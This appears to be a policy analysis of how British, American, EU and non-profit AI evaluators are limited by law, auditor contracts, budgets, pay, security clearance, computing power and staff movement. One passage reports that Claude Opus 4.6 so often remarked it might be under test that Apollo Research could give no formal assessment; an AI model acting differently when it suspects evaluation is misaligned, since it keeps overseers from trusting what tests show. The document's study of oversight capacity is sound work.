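In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he was confident that Trump wouldn't oppose a British law making AI companies' voluntary testing agreements compulsory. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes his remarks from The Times. His confidence now looks misplaced, but Britain never passed the law, so we don't know how Trump would have reacted.

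Such a law might have helped a little if the White House had only made a request. An American company isn't legally bound to do what an official asks, and a British duty would have given Anthropic a reason to refuse politely. But Anthropic would probably have complied anyway, because the US government can restrict exports of the company's models, as it did in June, while Britain could at most have fined the company or kept it out of a smaller market.

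A British law granting a right of access would have been almost useless against a formal export ban. Anthropic switched off the two models everywhere in June, which suggests that it would rather lose its foreign customers temporarily than risk breaking American law. The British law might not even have covered Mythos 5.1, which wasn't on sale in Britain.

A legal right would be more useful in a dispute with the company alone. If Washington had no objection to testing but OpenAI wanted to sell a model to British hospitals without letting UK AISI test it, a law could settle the matter. Disputes with Washington require an agreement between the two governments. It could set a deadline for the American review, let British testers join it, or at least guarantee that Britain gets the results. Narayan seems to understand how weak his position is. In remarks reported by The Indian Express, he said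 that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology", you have to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

### What private auditors' contracts allow

A request to keep models from British testers would not have affected an American evaluator such as METR, but other government orders could. Bloomberg reported that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A rule like that could exclude an American auditor's foreign employees as well as auditors based abroad.

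Most of a private auditor's limits, including how much time it has, come from its agreement with the developer. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research got an early version of the model less than two weeks before its release. The model's output so often included remarks that it might be in a test that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without designing new experiments. That would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

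Government testers don't necessarily get more time. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. But a short deadline harms an audit more than it harms testing with a standard set of questions, because auditors often don't know what to ask for until they have seen the first documents. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, took six days instead of the planned two.

Contracts also limit how deeply an auditor can look. METR had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. An auditor in this position can investigate what the company knows it has, but would struggle to discover a model or set of records that nobody had mentioned.

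A developer may also require an auditor to get approval before publishing. Before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had about four weeks with the model and could read its reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. Because some of this information was sensitive, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this and said that its other published reports had not needed such approval. Auditors who are shown more may be less free to publish, because developers seem to want more control over their reports.

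A private auditor's contract with a developer is legally binding, unlike CAISI's early memoranda, so the auditor can sue if the developer breaks it. But this protection ends with the contract, and nothing obliges the developer to sign another.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to give private auditors whatever they reasonably need. An Illinois auditor could then have a stronger legal claim to a developer's internal records than UK AISI or CAISI has, though probably not to classified test results.

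### Budgets and staff

The available figures mix annual budgets with single grants and promises, and they come from different years.

| Body | Annual money | One-off money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million per financial year (June 2026) | A further £120 million (October 2026), with no stated period | More than 100 technical staff (June 2026) |
| CAISI | About $10 million (2026) | None announced | About a dozen (2024) |
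| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | None announced | More than 125 in the whole Office (2025), with safety specialists only a part |
| METR | $13.6 million received (2024) | About $71 million in commitments over six months (August 2026) | Fewer than UK AISI's technical staff (January 2026 estimate) |

The figures for UK AISI's yearly budget and technical staff come from its own website. At recent exchange rates, its budget is roughly eight times CAISI's. The institute has grown quickly. In May 2024 it had just over 30 staff in London, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

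HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes the extra £120 million for UK AISI but gives no period for spending it, although it gives a three-year period for another institute's money. Over three years, £120 million would raise UK AISI's annual budget by about 60%. If UK AISI had to spend it all in one year, its budget would nearly triple for that year, and it would struggle to hire people it might not be able to keep.

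METR's $71 million consists of commitments, which donors may pay over several years, while the $13.6 million is what METR received in 2024. Spread over three years, the commitments would come to about $24 million a year, more than double CAISI's budget. METR, a non-profit, may therefore soon have more to spend on evaluation than the American government's institute. However, CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, and its budget doesn't include their salaries.

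Commercial testers such as Vals AI, which sells its work, are hard to compare with any of these because private American companies generally don't have to publish their accounts.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees to evaluate AI, based on the number of people who do similar work in nuclear safety and the life sciences. The estimate is rough but plausible. If a thorough yearly audit of one frontier developer required 20 full-time staff, auditing the five American developers that have agreements with CAISI would require 100. Testing Chinese models, investigating incidents and checking other auditors' work would require more.

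UK AISI is the only institute in the table that comes near this scale, but its specialists also do research and advise ministers. They have to prepare international standards for the G20, and in November 2026 Burnham offered their expertise to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office. A hundred specialists could do any one of these jobs well, but probably not all of them while auditing every leading developer.

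Britain is also creating new bodies that will need similar people. The October Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents caused by rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Investigating an incident takes many of the same skills as METR's work at OpenAI. If the unit hires its investigators from UK AISI, it won't add much to the government's overall capacity.

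### Pay

AI companies pay much more than governments do. According to Farrell, Britain partly got around this by counting the salaries of UK AISI's technical experts as research spending, which let the institute offer them double the usual civil service rate. The government also approved whole groups of posts at once to speed up hiring.

The EU AI Office has less freedom. Its technology specialists work on contracts that the Commission renews each year for up to six years. The Office began looking for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and still hadn't filled the post in April 2026. It has much stronger legal powers than UK AISI, including the right to evaluate models, but it may lack the staff to design evaluations and use those powers fully.

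Low pay matters most for red-teaming and white-box work. In red-teaming, a few exceptionally skilled people can find weaknesses that a larger team would miss, and the researchers who can do white-box work are the ones AI companies most want to hire. Low pay matters less for checking whether a company followed its own safety policy. A good financial auditor or former regulator could learn to do much of that work, and the large assurance firms already employ thousands of people with similar training.

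### Security clearance

More money can't quickly fix the shortage of staff with security clearances. Vetting often takes months, and the US grants clearances almost only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

Government institutes have an advantage in work that needs security clearance because they can draw on intelligence agencies. UK AISI's former interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Private firms can hire cleared staff too, but a small non-profit may find it hard to keep a secure office and a cleared team ready for occasional work.

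This shortage is most serious for tests of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons knowledge, and for audits of whether a company could protect its model weights against a foreign intelligence service. An uncleared team is adequate for most other audits. But governments will create an unnecessary shortage if they classify results too readily.

### Computing power

UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which no non-profit evaluator is likely to match. But many tests don't need them, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the tester only sends it questions or tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168, so any serious evaluator could afford a dozen attempts, though building the range took far more work than running it.

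Computing power matters much more when an evaluator wants to train a model further or study its internal workings. UK AISI can do this on its own machines with an open-weight model, but usually not with a closed one, because developers are reluctant to let the weights leave their premises. The evaluator must then ask the developer for computing time as well as access, and the developer can limit both.

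Evaluators also increasingly need AI models as tools. METR used OpenAI's models, free of charge, to read the transcripts of OpenAI's own agents. The British government has accepted much more help, up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from UK AISI. The lab will study biological threats and won't audit either company, but the government could still lose these credits in a dispute with the developers. An auditor could avoid this problem by running open-weight models on its own hardware, if they were good enough.

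### Movement between laboratories, institutes and auditors

The people who best understand frontier models have mostly worked for the companies that build them. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Developers take the institute seriously largely because of this experience, which also helps its staff recognise when a company's explanation doesn't make sense.

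People also move from government to AI developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told Narayan that this created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked him how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. The same question applies to anyone who joins a developer after seeing its competitors' unreleased models at an institute.

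An institute with more than 100 technical staff can lose two of its best red-teamers and carry on, but the same loss might force a small evaluator to abandon a whole subject, such as biology or scheming. Longer contracts would help public bodies keep staff, and steady multi-year funding would help non-profits do so more than a single large donation.

Applying strict conflict-of-interest rules equally to all auditing work would worsen every one of these shortages. The rules matter most in audits of a company's conduct, where an auditor who used to work there would have to judge whether former colleagues told the truth, and where experience of building frontier models is least needed. The rules can be looser for technical tests if someone else repeats part of the work.
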